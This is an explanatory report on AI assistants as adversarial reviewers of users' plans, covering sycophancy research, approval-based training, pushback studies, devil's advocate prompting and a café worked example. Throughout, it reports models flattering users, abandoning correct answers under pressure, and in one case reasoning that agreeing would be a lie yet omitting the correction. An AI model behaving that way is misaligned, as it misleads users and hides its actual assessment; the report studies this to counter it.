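# AI assistants as adversarial reviewers of a user's reasoning

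## What an adversarial reviewer is and why assistants tend to agree

An adversarial reviewer is an AI assistant set up to find faults in a user's argument, plan or decision. It produces critiques, which are objections to particular claims or steps in the user's reasoning, and the user still makes the decision. People have long done this job for one another in courtrooms, universities and planning meetings. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such a reviewer practical for almost any decision. But developers have mostly trained these models to be agreeable helpers, and an assistant that drops a critique as soon as the user objects is a poor reviewer.

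Suppose a shop owner wants to open a second branch because sales at the first rose 30% last year. A fact-checker would check whether sales rose 30%. An adviser would recommend a decision, perhaps to wait a year. A tutor would ask questions meant to build the owner's skill, such as how to tell a lasting rise from a temporary one. An adversarial reviewer would attack the step from the figure to the plan by pointing out that a competitor down the street closed last year, so the rise may be a one-off that a second branch cannot repeat. That objection can be a good one even if the figure is correct and opening the branch is the right decision overall.

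Real systems blur these roles. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, collects designs that cast the assistant as a provocateur, an antagonist or a coach. One project it describes lets students switch an assistant between "Tell me the answer" and "Ask me a question". An adversarial reviewer would add a third setting, "Tell me what is wrong with my answer".

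### Confirmation bias and sycophancy

Users are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and to give it more weight. In a classic demonstration published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed "rising by two", tried triples like 8, 10, 12, heard that these fitted, and announced the wrong rule. The real rule was any three rising numbers. Trying a triple that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 10, would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule too. An adversarial reviewer's job is to propose tests like this one.

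The fault on the model's side is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines it by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the truth. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic if the model answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer. Otherwise, the model might simply not know the answer. If the user claims 6 and the model answers 6, the agreement is genuine.

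The same researchers then looked for these behaviours inside several open models. They averaged a model's internal activity over examples with a behaviour, subtracted the average over examples without it, and added the resulting "direction" back in while the model was running. Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise each had their own direction, and strengthening or weakening one barely affected the others. Most of the test questions were about simple sums and facts, so the result may not carry over cleanly to arguments about business plans. If it does, removing flattery from an assistant will not stop it from conceding, and it should be possible to reduce false agreement without making the model contradict users who are right.

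Assistants flatter users most on the sort of material people would bring to a reviewer. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's praise exceeded what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's likely ability warranted. The overall rate was 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15% for GPT-5.4, but on moral reasoning the rates were 42% and 54%. On chemistry questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 0.3%. A plan or a judgement call is more like a moral question than a chemistry question.

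The two faults also reinforce each other. A user states a view, the model endorses it, and the user takes the endorsement as evidence. Cheng (2026) found in *Science* that when users wanted personal advice, models affirmed their actions 49% more often than people did. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that users became more convinced they were right and preferred the agreeable model.

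### How training on approval produces agreement

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to behave as an assistant. In one common approach, which TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) explains for general readers, people compare answers and pick the better one. Developers train a scoring system, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The assistant also picks up anything the raters favour unintentionally. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic examined such preference data and found that raters were more likely to favour replies that matched the user's stated views. Raters sometimes preferred a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such an answer higher.

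A slight preference for agreement in the ratings can become a strong one in the assistant. A typical reward model assigns scores r(A) and r(B) to answers A and B so that the probability of a rater preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If raters pick the agreeable answer over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time, the gap in scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers then train the assistant to score higher, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so an assistant that used to agree half the time would agree about 88% of the time. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, so the figures are only an illustration.

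On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 because it had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. LaMontagne recalls in *AI Sycophancy* that the chatbot would tell users with risky business ideas that their ideas were good. According to TWiT.tv, OpenAI explained that several changes, including the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened a reward signal that was holding sycophancy in check.

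Memory seems to make assistants more likely to agree. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a stored profile of its user raised agreement by 45%. Some of this may have little to do with information about the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added context was synthetic. Still, an assistant with months of stored information about someone is probably not the best choice to review that person's plans, at least with its memory switched on.

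### How readily models give way in late 2026

In early November 2026 the University of Cincinnati publicised work that its researchers and colleagues at Texas A&M had presented at EMNLP, a major conference on language AI. The researchers found that, with enough pushback, a chatbot would repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. TWiT.tv's account of the work does not name the models. It cites the university as saying that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

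A September preprint from the same two universities, *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), does list its models. In it, one model played a mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns. The simulated user could never concede and had to make a new argument each time, choosing from 24 tactics. Half of the 800 conversations with commercial models began with a question that assumed a false fact, and half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. The researchers counted a model as having collapsed only when it asserted the falsehood or stereotype in its own voice, without conditions.

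| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | False facts: by turn 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 5 | Stereotypes: by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations, depending on the model, in which the first answer was already wrong. In the rest, the model first answered correctly, so ignorance does not explain why it gave in. Where Tang and colleagues could see a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they examined. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. The researchers suggest that models hold out better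 on stereotypes because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes but do not similarly train them to stand by correct facts. That is plausible, though they did not test it.

People are more likely to argue for 25 turns about their own plans than about how traffic lights work, and to do so with feeling. Emotional appeals were the most damaging tactic, weakening the model's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for faulty logical arguments. The delay before a model gives in also matters for testing. In *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark with five user turns per conversation, only 6% of the sycophancy failures occurred in the model's first reply. An evaluator who reads only an adversarial reviewer's opening critique will miss nearly all such failures.

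The experiment closest to reviewing is Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026), in which nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged texts on questions such as whether they were toxic or machine-written. The researchers then challenged the verdicts. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of them, depending on the model, and a second model that adapted its arguments changed 62% to 91%. Repeating the question or altering it trivially changed only 2% to 9%. The most effective first objection was a made-up claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, which immediately changed about 27% of verdicts. Most changes were away from the correct label. The researchers deliberately chose items on which models were likely to be unsure, so the rates should be lower for clearer cases.

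*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study with much lower figures, in which seven models affirmed a repeated falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. The figures are lower partly because they count responses rather than conversations. A model that affirms a falsehood in 5% of its responses, independently each time, will do so at least once in 72% of 25-turn conversations. Repetition also puts less pressure on a model than fresh arguments do. When Tang and colleagues replaced their adaptive user with fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%.

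There is little evidence on newer models. A report that UNESCO and University College London launched in November 2026 found that all 15 models in its pushback experiment gave up a significant share of their correct climate answers, mostly at the first objection. The report gives no results by model for that experiment, which Illingworth (2026) criticises in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. The presenter Mikah Sargent tried GPT-6 for TWiT.tv and found it firmer. It held to two correct facts through three pushes each. But when given an invented quarrel between friends, it first clearly blamed one of them, then blamed that friend "only slightly" after two pushes that added no new facts. This is only a handful of chats, but the pattern is worrying for anyone building a reviewer, because most of what a reviewer says is judgement rather than fact.

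An assistant that never gave way would also be a poor reviewer, because users sometimes have a good reply to an objection and the assistant should then drop it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that work against sycophancy should preserve this ability to update.

### Four methods of attack

Designers have mostly borrowed their methods from older human practices.

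- A devil's advocate is a person or model assigned to argue against the favoured view, whatever its own assessment. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official had the task of arguing against candidates for sainthood.
- In a debate, two AI advocates argue opposite answers and a judge, who may be a person or a model, decides between them. The human ancestor is the trial with opposing lawyers, and Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the AI version in 2018.
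- A critique model is one that developers have trained specifically to write critiques of a given piece of work. Its forerunners are the editor and the peer reviewer, who mark faults in a text without having to argue for the opposite conclusion.
- In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it as an exercise for project teams, and an assistant can take part by supplying some of the explanations.

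### Measuring whether objections help

The experiments on these methods share a small vocabulary. The examples below return to the shop owner.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Following an AI when it is wrong | The owner drops a sound plan because the assistant misread the accounts |
| Underreliance | Failing to follow an AI when it is right | The owner waves away a correct warning about the lease |
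| Precision | The share of raised objections that are sound | Four of eight objections hold up: 50% |
| Recall | The share of real faults that get raised | The plan has five real faults and the reviewer raises four: 80% |
| Calibration | How well a person's stated confidence matches how often that person is right | Of ten forecasts the owner made with 90% confidence, nine come true |
| Helpful reversal | A change of mind from a wrong answer to the right one | The owner gives up a branch that would have failed |
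| Harmful reversal | A change of mind from the right answer to a wrong one | The owner gives up a branch that would have paid |

An objection can correct an error, unsettle a correct belief, or be ignored. We should judge every method by how often its objections lead to each outcome. Precision and recall do not measure this, because they describe the critiques rather than what the user does with them.

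The answer also depends on how often users are right before they hear any objection. Let p be the share who start out right, h the share of mistaken users who switch to the right answer after review, and k the share of correct users who switch to a wrong one. The reviewer then changes overall accuracy by (1 − p)h − pk. If users start out right 80% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 30% of the mistaken ones but misleads 10% of the others, accuracy falls by two percentage points. To break even with these users, the reviewer has to be four times as likely to correct a mistaken user as to mislead a correct one.

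## Eliciting the user's argument and choosing what to attack

Before an adversarial reviewer raises any objection, the user should write down their conclusion, their reasons for it and how confident they are, preferably as a percentage. The reasons give the reviewer something specific to attack. The conclusion and confidence level let an evaluator see afterwards whether a critique changed the user's mind, and in which direction. Users' later recollections are less reliable, because people who have just heard a good objection tend to believe they had doubts all along.

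Writing down a view gives a sycophantic model something to agree with. A designer can reduce this risk a little by hiding the overall confidence figure from the model, which can look for faults without it. The evaluator still needs the figure.

### Committing before the assistant speaks

People who see someone else's answer early tend to adjust from it instead of thinking afresh, a bias known as anchoring. Asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer is meant to prevent this. Like checklists and enforced pauses, it is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision. The experiments below all used AI recommendations or general AI help, not critiques, so they apply to an adversarial reviewer only by analogy.

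Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them either to answer first, to click a button to see the advice, or to wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the forcing designs copied the mistake 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the advice at once. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost when people saw the wrong advice at once.

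Across questions with right and wrong advice combined, the forcing designs made no difference (57% against 56%). Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, which they pooled. The study does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait, though it is often cited in support of answering first.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two later experiments that directly tested the order in which people make a judgment and see an AI's assessment. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendants were guilty. Half saw the AI's assessment before judging and half saw it afterwards. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the testimony. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when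 people saw them before judging.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports the test closest to what a reviewer would ask of a user. In the study, 240 trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan, a rationale for it and a confidence level. One group chose before seeing AI advice, another chose afterwards, and a third had no AI. Half of the advice was misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice was to treat the silence as a lack of engagement.

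| Outcome | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and rationale, after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and rationale, after sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The gap after sound advice was not statistically significant. If the true loss is one percentage point, judging first is better on balance when more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. But the sample was too small to rule out a loss of around 12 points, which would put the threshold above 40%.

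People defend what they have already written down, so asking users to state their argument first may make them less open to objections. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eight of them recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and they then revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with it. The AI was right on 94% of findings. The radiologists who answered first ended up at 90%, and those who saw the AI's answers from the start at 91%, which is too small a difference to mean much. The AI gave a verdict and a confidence score but no reasons. A reviewer that explains its objections might persuade experts more often, but this experiment didn't test that.

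As a simple precaution, the assistant can start by asking the user what evidence would change their conclusion, so that conceding later feels less like a defeat. None of these experiments included this step.

The user also needs enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with plenty of time wrote better essays when they worked alone first and used a language model late. Under time pressure, those who had the model from the start did best. A long form about reasons and confidence is probably a mistake for a user with ten minutes to decide.

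### Three ways to attack an argument

Once the reasons are on the page, a reviewer can attack them in three ways.

- **Deny a premise.** One of the reasons is false.
- **Deny the support.** The reasons may be true, but the conclusion does not follow from them.
- **Argue for the opposite conclusion.** Whatever the merits of the user's reasons, separate evidence points the other way.

Argumentation theorists distinguish between undermining, undercutting and rebutting an argument. The philosopher John Pollock illustrated undercutting with an object that looks red. You conclude that it is red, then learn that a red light is shining on it. This takes away your reason for thinking the object is red, but doesn't show that it is some other colour.

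When a reviewer successfully attacks the support for a conclusion, the question is open again, and the conclusion may still be right. People easily miss this, which can lead them to abandon a good plan. For example, a shop owner might want to open a second branch because sales rose 30% after a competitor closed. Showing that this is a weak reason does not show that the branch would fail. A reviewer should therefore make clear whether it is attacking the conclusion or only the support for it, for instance by adding "this does not show that the plan is wrong, only that this reason for it is weak".

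If the assistant argues for the opposite conclusion, the user ends up with two conflicting arguments and no account of where the first one goes wrong. The natural response is to keep the original argument.

### Critical questions for common types of argument

A reviewer who knows the three kinds of attack still needs to work out where a particular argument is likely to be weak. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of everyday argument, called argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for each. The questions differ between schemes because an appeal to an expert, for example, tends to fail in different places from an analogy.

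*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates critical questions with arguments about sunscreen. Suppose someone argues that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr Smith says it is unnecessary in May. You could question the premise (what exactly did Dr Smith say?), the support (is Dr Smith an expert in skin care?) or the conclusion (does the claim fit what is known about the sun in May?). If they argue instead that you don't need sunscreen because they were fine without it yesterday, the questions are about the comparison: whether today's weather is similar, whether you will be outside for as long, and whether your skin is like theirs.

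### A worked example: the second café

A café owner wants to open a second shop. The owner gives three reasons: the first café is profitable, the new street is busy, and the two shops can share staff. The owner is 80% confident that the new shop will make money.

The reviewer should first lay out the user's argument, including its unstated assumptions. It should then ask the user to correct any misreadings, because attacking an argument the user never made wastes time.

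| Reason | Unstated assumption | Type of argument | Critical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first café is profitable | Whatever makes it profitable will carry over | Analogy | How do the two sites differ? |
| The new street is busy | Enough passers-by will stop and buy | Sign | Who are these people, and do they have time to stop? |
| The shops can share staff | Sharing will keep the wage bill down | Cause and effect | What could stop sharing from saving money? |

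The map suggests plenty of objections. Here is one of each kind:

- **Deny a premise:** "You cannot share staff, because both cafés will be busiest between eight and ten in the morning."
- **Deny the support:** "The street is busy with commuters hurrying to the station. That does not show that they will stop for coffee."
- **Argue for the opposite conclusion:** "Three cafés have opened on that street in five years and all three have closed. Yours will probably lose money too."

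All three sound reasonable, but the owner's figures can help the reviewer choose among them. The owner expects 180 customers a day for 26 days a month, each bringing in £3 after ingredients, which makes £14,040. Monthly costs with shared staff are £12,500, leaving a profit of £1,540.

If the objection about staff is right, the owner has to hire an extra part-timer for £1,000 a month. The shop still makes a profit of £540.

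The objection about commuters is more serious. The shop needs 161 customers a day to make a profit, and the figure of 180 is a guess based on how busy the street looks. With 150 customers a day, the shop would lose £800 a month even if sharing staff worked perfectly.

The three closures are worrying, but how much they matter depends on why the cafés closed. If the cause was high rent, the owner has already included rent in the costs. If the cause was that commuters walked past, the closures are better evidence for the second objection rather than a new objection.

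The reviewer should therefore lead with the commuters, even if the owner thinks the staffing objection is more likely to be true, because the staffing objection wouldn't change the decision. For each objection, a reviewer can ask first whether the decision would change if it were right, then how likely it is to be right, and finally how easily the user could find out. The owner could spend a few mornings counting customers at a nearby kiosk, or run a stall on the street for a week. The staffing problem should stay on the list, since without sharing, the shop would need 174 customers a day instead of 161.

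### How well models ask critical questions

A person chose the objections in the café example. To test how well models can do this, Calvo Figueras and Agerri built a benchmark from 220 passages of real argument. The passages came from the 2016 US presidential debates and Reddit discussion of them, a BBC radio programme on moral questions, and a public consultation on airline rules. The researchers generated 4,976 critical questions about them, some from Walton's templates and some with Llama 3 70B, an open model. Journalists and fact-checkers then sorted the questions into three categories.

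- A **useful** question is one whose answer could challenge an argument in the passage.
- An **unhelpful** question is valid but unlikely to challenge anything, for instance because everyone knows the answer.
- An **invalid** question cannot challenge the arguments at all. It may be unrelated, badly reasoned or so general that it would fit any text, it may bring in concepts that the passage does not contain, or it may only test reading comprehension.

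For the café owner, "Do commuters on this street stop for coffee?" would be useful. "Is the first café really profitable?" would be unhelpful if the accounts are in order, and "Have you considered the risks?" would be invalid. The annotators judged 61% of the questions useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid. They did not always agree on the category. In the last trial round before the main work, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

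The researchers then asked 11 models for three questions on each of 34 test passages, and scored these questions by matching them to ones that people had already labelled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 57% of its questions useful across three ways of matching. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini both scored 54%, and the weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 42%. The scores are probably a little low, because a question with no match counted as not useful. The test passages were also among the harder ones. More importantly, the newest of these models dates from April 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would ask a useful question.

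Some of these failures are still worth checking for in newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept using one template, asking what evidence supported a given claim. It scored well because it chose good claims to ask about, but a user would soon tire of the repetition. Models were also very poor at judging questions. When three models labelled questions directly, without human-labelled examples to match against, their agreement with people never rose above 0.1. A designer who wants a model to filter its own objections should first check that the filter agrees with human experts.

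The benchmark score roughly measures precision, not recall, so a model could score 100% and still miss the worst flaw in a passage. A model also gets no extra credit for finding the objection on which a decision depends. A question about whether the café's staff could work in both shops would count as useful, just like the one about the commuters.

### AI-Assisted Critical Thinking

AI-Assisted Critical Thinking is a system that finds faults in a user's reasoning by calculation. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built it around a predictive model trained on past cases and tested it on house prices (*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*). The user sees eight facts about a house, such as its age and living area, and predicts whether it sold for under $100,000, between $100,000 and $200,000, or over $200,000. The user also selects the facts that support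 the prediction and states how confident they are in it.

The predictive model then estimates the probability of the user's answer given only the facts the user selected. It fills in the other facts with values drawn from houses in its training data, repeats this 5,000 times, and averages the results. In an invented example, a user predicts a high price because the house has a large living area and five bedrooms, and the model puts the probability of a high price at 0.60 based on those two facts. The system looks for three kinds of fault.

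1. **Missing evidence.** The system adds each fact the user left out, one at a time, and recalculates. If adding the house's age of 70 years lowers the probability to 0.45, the user has overlooked evidence against the prediction. A rise would mean that the user had overlooked evidence in its favour. The system ignores changes of 0.04 or less.
2. **Unreliable evidence.** It removes each fact the user relied on. If the probability rises to 0.66 without the five bedrooms, the bedrooms were counting against a high price, perhaps because they mean smaller rooms.
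3. **Conflicting evidence.** It looks for the set of facts that best supports a different answer. If the model gives that answer a probability above one in three, which is what guessing among three price bands would yield, the system presents it as a rival argument.

The system first shows the user where their reasoning matches the model's, then goes through the faults in the order above. Each time, it has the user estimate how the change would affect their confidence before showing the model's figure. It then shows how often the same pattern held among real houses in the data, if there are enough of them, and the user can revise their answer, reasons or confidence. The system never shows which price band the model predicts.

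The system can make two of the three kinds of attack. It tests the support for a conclusion by looking for missing and unreliable evidence, and it argues for a different conclusion by looking for conflicting evidence. It cannot deny a premise, because it takes every fact about the house as given. If the café owner were wrong about sharing staff, a system like this would not detect the mistake. It also needs a large set of comparable cases with known outcomes. Tian and colleagues had 2,930 house sales, and few people planning a second café have anything similar.

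#### The trial

The trial had 402 participants in four groups. The first worked alone. The second received the model's prediction as a recommendation, with an explanation and a confidence score. The third saw evidence for and against each price band but no prediction, and the fourth used AI-Assisted Critical Thinking. Participants with an AI did five tasks alone, then ten with its help, then five more alone. The predictive model was right on 80% of the tasks.

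| Measure | Plain recommendations | AI-Assisted Critical Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance: agreed with the model when it was wrong | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Underreliance: disagreed with the model when it was right | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.89 |

All four differences were statistically significant. But people who used AI-Assisted Critical Thinking were not significantly more accurate than any other group. People who saw plain recommendations or a display of the evidence on each side were more accurate than those who worked alone. None of the systems had a significant effect on learning, measured by how much people improved at the task without help.

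The reliance figures explain why accuracy did not improve. The model was right on eight in ten tasks, and on those the extra underreliance lowered overall accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, the lower overreliance raised overall accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and probably less, since someone who avoids one wrong price band can still choose another. At these rates, the system would lead to higher accuracy than plain recommendations only if the predictive model were wrong on more than about 38% of tasks.

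Some of the drop in overreliance may also come from hiding the model's prediction rather than from the critiques. People using AI-Assisted Critical Thinking never saw the prediction, so for them "overreliance" means happening to give the same wrong answer as the model. The group that saw evidence on each side is the better comparison, because it did not see a prediction either. Tian and colleagues report no significant difference in overreliance between that group and the one that received critiques.

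Overreliance fell significantly only among people who knew something about housing markets, those very familiar with AI, and those with at least a bachelor's degree. These people may have found it easier to interpret a string of changing probabilities, but with the sample divided in several ways, some of the differences could be due to chance.

Of 102 users who compared the system's critiques with plain recommendations, 75 preferred the recommendations and 22 preferred the critiques. Users complained mostly about getting too much information and being made to doubt their own answers. Tian and colleagues suggest a version that would raise only the most serious fault and show the rest on request, but they have not yet tested it.

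## Prompting an assistant to argue against the user

The easiest way to get objections from an assistant is to ask for them. A user can type "argue against this", or a developer can put the request in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Either way, the model plays devil's advocate, a role that researchers have studied in human groups for about half a century.

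### What human devil's advocates achieve

In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they heard a devil's advocate criticise an expert's recommendation than when they heard the recommendation alone. Dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the decision-makers hear both, had no reliable advantage over the recommendation alone. An objector therefore does not seem to need a plan of their own.

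David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking in groups working on a business case. Groups that used either method made better recommendations, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out hidden assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

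Both results come from advocates who were playing a part. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared three versions of that role with a group member who sincerely held the minority view. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to come up with more and better ideas than any of the role-players did. The study measured ideas rather than whether groups reached the right answer, so it does not contradict Schwenk. Assigned dissent can be better than none and still be less effective than sincere dissent.

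### Whether a model's dissent is assigned or sincere

A model told to disagree is an assigned advocate, and would attack the opposite plan just as readily. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, told the model in their experiment which view to oppose, so its dissent was no more genuine than a human role-player's. They had hoped that language models could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any group member in an awkward position, and a model does spare people the awkwardness.

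A designer can get closer to sincere dissent by asking the model for its assessment before showing it the user's view, then having it argue only where the two differ. Whether or not a model can believe anything, its objection is more informative if it was also allowed to agree.

Designers often tell users that the dissent is assigned. Chiang and colleagues told participants that a devil's advocate would join the discussion, and marked its messages with a red skull. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) instead instructed their model not to reveal what type of message it was sending, so people saw an unlabelled argument for a rival option. Neither experiment compared the same objections with and without a label, so the downside of labelling is unknown. Without a label, though, a user may mistake an assigned objection for the model's actual verdict.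 It is probably best to label the objections and give the verdict separately.

### Building the prompt

Take the café owner from the previous section, who wants to open a second shop. A weak prompt would be:

> Play devil's advocate on my plan to open a second café.

This gives the model a role and nothing else. It will probably produce a list of risks that would fit any café, such as competition, rising costs and staff turnover. A stronger prompt also sets a target, demands evidence, says when to concede and says when to stop:

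> You are reviewing my plan for a second café. Find the faults that could change my decision. Start with my estimate of 180 customers a day, which is a guess based on how busy the street looks. The shop loses money below 161. Then check the rest of the plan. For each objection, name the step you are attacking, give your evidence, and suggest something I could check within two weeks. If you are guessing, say so. Do not invent figures. If I reply with a new fact or a better argument, tell me which objection it answers and withdraw that objection. Do not withdraw one because I repeat myself, get upset or say that other people agree with me. Raise at most three objections, and stop when I have answered each one or decided how to check it. If nothing you find would change my decision, tell me that.

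If the plan's owner alone chooses which claim the model should argue against, they may pick one that is easy to defend, so the prompt also asks the model to examine the rest of the plan.

Demanding evidence guards against a problem in Chiang and colleagues' chat logs, where the advocate kept urging participants to consider facts that weren't in the case file, and they made fun of it. Córdova and colleagues told their model not to make up facts about the options. Giving the model documents, such as a count of customers at a nearby kiosk, also helps. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a prompt contained both a user's belief and a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models sided more often with the source. But the source only has to look reliable, so a bad document could mislead the reviewer.

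The rule for conceding follows a distinction in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* between changing an answer in response to what a user says, which is fine in itself, and giving an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. If the owner replies, "I counted on three mornings and the kiosk served over 200 people each day", the reviewer should narrow its objection or drop it. If the reply is "Trust me, I know this street", the reviewer should give that some weight, since the owner may well know the street, but should still ask for a count.

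Without a stopping rule, a model told to object will keep objecting. Chiang and colleagues' devil's advocate sometimes repeated one argument until people tuned it out, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A developer can enforce the rule in software instead of relying on the model to follow it. To catch repeated objections, Lee, Hwang and colleagues added a checker that measured how similar messages were in meaning (*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026).

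### "Argue against this" and "say whether this is right"

When a user asks an assistant to argue against a plan, the fact that it objects is not evidence that the plan is bad. Suppose 100 users bring plans to an assistant, and 20 of the plans are bad. If every user asks it to argue against the plan, all 100 get objections, and the chance that any one of the plans is bad is still 20%. Each user has to judge the objections on their merits.

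Now suppose the owners ask whether a plan is right, and the assistant rejects 12 of the 20 bad plans and 12 of the 80 good ones. Half of the 24 rejected plans are bad, compared with 8 of the 76 approved plans, or about 11%. Both rejections and approvals are therefore useful, even though the assistant is often wrong.

Sycophancy makes the assistant's approval less informative. If the assistant tends to approve, and rejects only four of the bad plans and four of the good ones, then 17% of the approved plans are bad, which is barely better than not asking. Prompting it to "argue against this" avoids the problem at first, because disagreeing now pleases the user. But it can also persuade users to abandon good plans, and this danger grows when nobody argues the other side.

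A sensible compromise is to make both requests, in separate conversations. In one, the user presents the plan as somebody else's and asks for a verdict with a probability. In the other, the user asks for the strongest objections. If the verdict is favourable and the objections are weak, the user has some reason to go ahead. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to one request or the other and then checked their decisions, so this advice rests on the arithmetic and on research on sycophancy.

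### Tests of instructions that reduce agreement

Instructing a chatbot to disagree changes how people behave in the conversation. Jason Lee's Korean-language *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online that October. Each of 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that affirmed the user's views, one that challenged them, and a popular model with its usual settings.

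People who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. People who talked to the affirming one enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. The unmodified model had much the same effects as the affirming one, so a user who wants a challenge has to ask for it. Longer replies and a feeling of having learned more do not show that anyone actually learned more or made a better decision.

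Jason Lee also reports a Georgia Tech simulation, publicised on October 22, 2026, in which a single instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. This reduction is relative, so if 40 replies in 100 had endorsed the delusion, about 10 still would. The simulation measured what models wrote, not how real people responded, and a delusion is a much clearer error than an optimistic sales forecast.

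An average reduction can also hide an effect that fades. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried several remedies on models that were already affirming a simulated user's delusions. These included telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and having it assess the conversation so far. Each produced clear pushback, but within a few turns, once the simulated user returned to the delusion, the models went back to affirming it.

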